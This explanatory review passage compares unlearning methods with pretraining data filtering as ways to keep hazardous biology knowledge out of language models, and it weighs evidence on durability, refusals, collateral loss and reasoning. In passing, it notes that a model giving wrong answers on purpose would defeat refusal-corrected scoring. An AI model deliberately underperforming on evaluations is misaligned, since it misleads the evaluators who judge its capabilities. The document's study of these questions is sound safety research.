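Before filtering drew much attention, researchers mostly tried to remove knowledge from finished models, an approach called unlearning. A well-known 2024 method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model further to disrupt its internal processing of a chosen subject without affecting its processing of other subjects.

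Such methods can produce low scores, but they often suppress the knowledge rather than remove it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology from small models trained on Wikipedia and found that it returned far more readily after RMU than after filtering. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested several newer methods and found that none fully erased what it was meant to remove. A low biology score after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that a model can be generally capable without hazardous knowledge, because the model may still have that knowledge.

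*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering pretraining data among the most durable defences for models that anyone can download. The evidence from protein models is less encouraging. According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the study by Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the institute, shows that filtering is effective and selective but not necessarily durable.

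### Knowing less and refusing more

A model can score badly on hazardous biology because it lacks the knowledge or because it declines to answer. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and the tester counts refusals as wrong:

| | Questions answered | Correct answers | Raw score | Score on questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that refuses half the questions | 50 | 40 | 40% | 80% |
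| Model that lacks the knowledge | 100 | 40 | 40% | 40% |

The raw scores are the same, but the first model probably knows twice as much. If testers looked only at raw scores, a developer could make it appear that biology performance no longer rises with general capability just by making its newest model more cautious. The refusal-corrected score distinguishes caution from lack of knowledge, unless a model gives wrong answers on purpose.

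Some research on unlearning does not separate refusing to answer from forgetting the answer. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to respond to WMDP biology questions by explaining why it will not answer and suggesting a harmless alternative. This may be a useful safeguard, but the model's refusal is not evidence that it forgot anything. *Deep Ignorance* does not have this problem because it never trained its filtered models to refuse.

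Data filtering and refusal training can work together. Rathi and Radford tested whether a model must know a subject to recognise questions it should decline, by training their models to refuse medical questions but answer others. Models that had never seen the medical words refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more non-medical questions. Models trained without whole medical documents did worse, refusing non-medical questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think a model can easily tell familiar from unfamiliar material, which is enough for a blanket refusal but not for finer distinctions within medicine.

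Refusals and ignorance also affect legitimate users differently. The refusals that ended Turner's automated fact-checking came from a rule about what the models should discuss, and a developer could relax that rule for a biosecurity researcher. Relaxing the rule would not help the researcher if the model had never learned the subject.

### The cost to legitimate biology

WMDP's biology questions include some about the modified viruses that doctors use to deliver gene therapy, so even a perfect filter would make a model less useful to some medical researchers. Real filters also remove harmless text. According to Shilov and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues' classifier flagged 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44% of all the documents it flagged were ones it was meant to catch.

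Filtering harms performance in neighbouring subjects first. Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively mainly worsened performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, although they saw no significant loss at the threshold they chose. Rathi and Radford's more precise filter slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on other sciences. Shilov and colleagues' strict filter for biology also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

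General benchmarks can easily miss such losses. Four of MMLU's 57 subjects are closely related to biology. If a filter lowered a model's score by 10 points in each of those four and did not change the others, the average over all subjects would fall by only 0.7 points. A model can therefore show "no loss of general capability" and still have a loss that a biologist would notice. MMLU's questions are also much easier than a working virologist's problems, and none of these studies asked biologists to use a filtered model for their work.

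Developers might avoid some of the loss of useful knowledge by giving different users different versions of a model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting trusted users connect a filtered model to a database of the missing knowledge, which should work because the model can still use what it reads. Roland and colleagues instead train a single model that keeps each sensitive subject in a separate module, so the developer can switch off the virology module for the public and leave it on for a vaccine laboratory. In their tests, switching off a module removed knowledge about as well as filtering did, and better when half the labels were missing. They caution that it may be impossible to separate a harmful ability cleanly from a useful one that overlaps with it.

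### Facts and problem-solving

The filtering results are good evidence that factual knowledge of hazardous biology does not have to rise with general capability. They fit the "contingent" explanation, in which models learn what developers train them on. But practical laboratory problems require reasoning as well as facts. If a model solves them mainly by general reasoning, filtering will leave much of that ability intact, and the ability will improve as the model's reasoning does.

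Several findings suggest that this could happen. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use biological knowledge as soon as it was provided to them, and current models can often search the web for information they lack. The protein models, trained without any viral proteins, still made about a third of the normal progress on viruses.

Some evidence also suggests that reasoning can't fully substitute for knowledge. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) made three models unlearn 20 well-known methods in computer science, then asked them to solve problems that required those methods. There were nine methods that none of the models could reinvent without hints, although the models remained good at mathematics and programming in general. The more complex methods were harder to reinvent, and hints helped considerably. The models' success with the other eleven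 may overstate their inventiveness, because unlearning may have left traces of the original methods. Missing knowledge of biology could be even harder to work out, because many biological facts come only from experiments, while a model can work out an algorithm by logic alone.

None of the filtering studies tested troubleshooting directly, and small models may be too weak to show whether filtering reduces it. On the VCT, where guessing gets about 3% of five-statement questions right, a 6.9-billion-parameter model from *Deep Ignorance* would probably score close to zero with or without the filter. A useful experiment would compare two models strong enough to do well on the VCT, trained identically except for the filter and tested with refusals switched off. If the filtered model did much worse on WMDP but nearly as well on the VCT, practical virology would depend mostly on general reasoning,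 and filtering would offer little protection as models improved. If it did much worse on both, developers could use filtering to keep practical ability low as well. Testing both models again with web access would show how much of the difference a search engine could make up.

No such comparison appears to be public. The largest language models with published results for both a filtered and an unfiltered version are still those in *Deep Ignorance*. The largest model in Ren and colleagues' 2024 study of WMDP had about 26 times as many parameters. Cost is one reason, since training a second frontier model just for comparison would be very expensive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that experiments on pretraining data can be expensive and error-prone, and that results come slowly.

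Several developers say they filter training data, but they publish too little for outsiders to learn from their filtering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that documentation for new models often omits how much text the developer removed. It also lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from text that a filter has passed as harmless. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing personal information and adult content from the training text, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.
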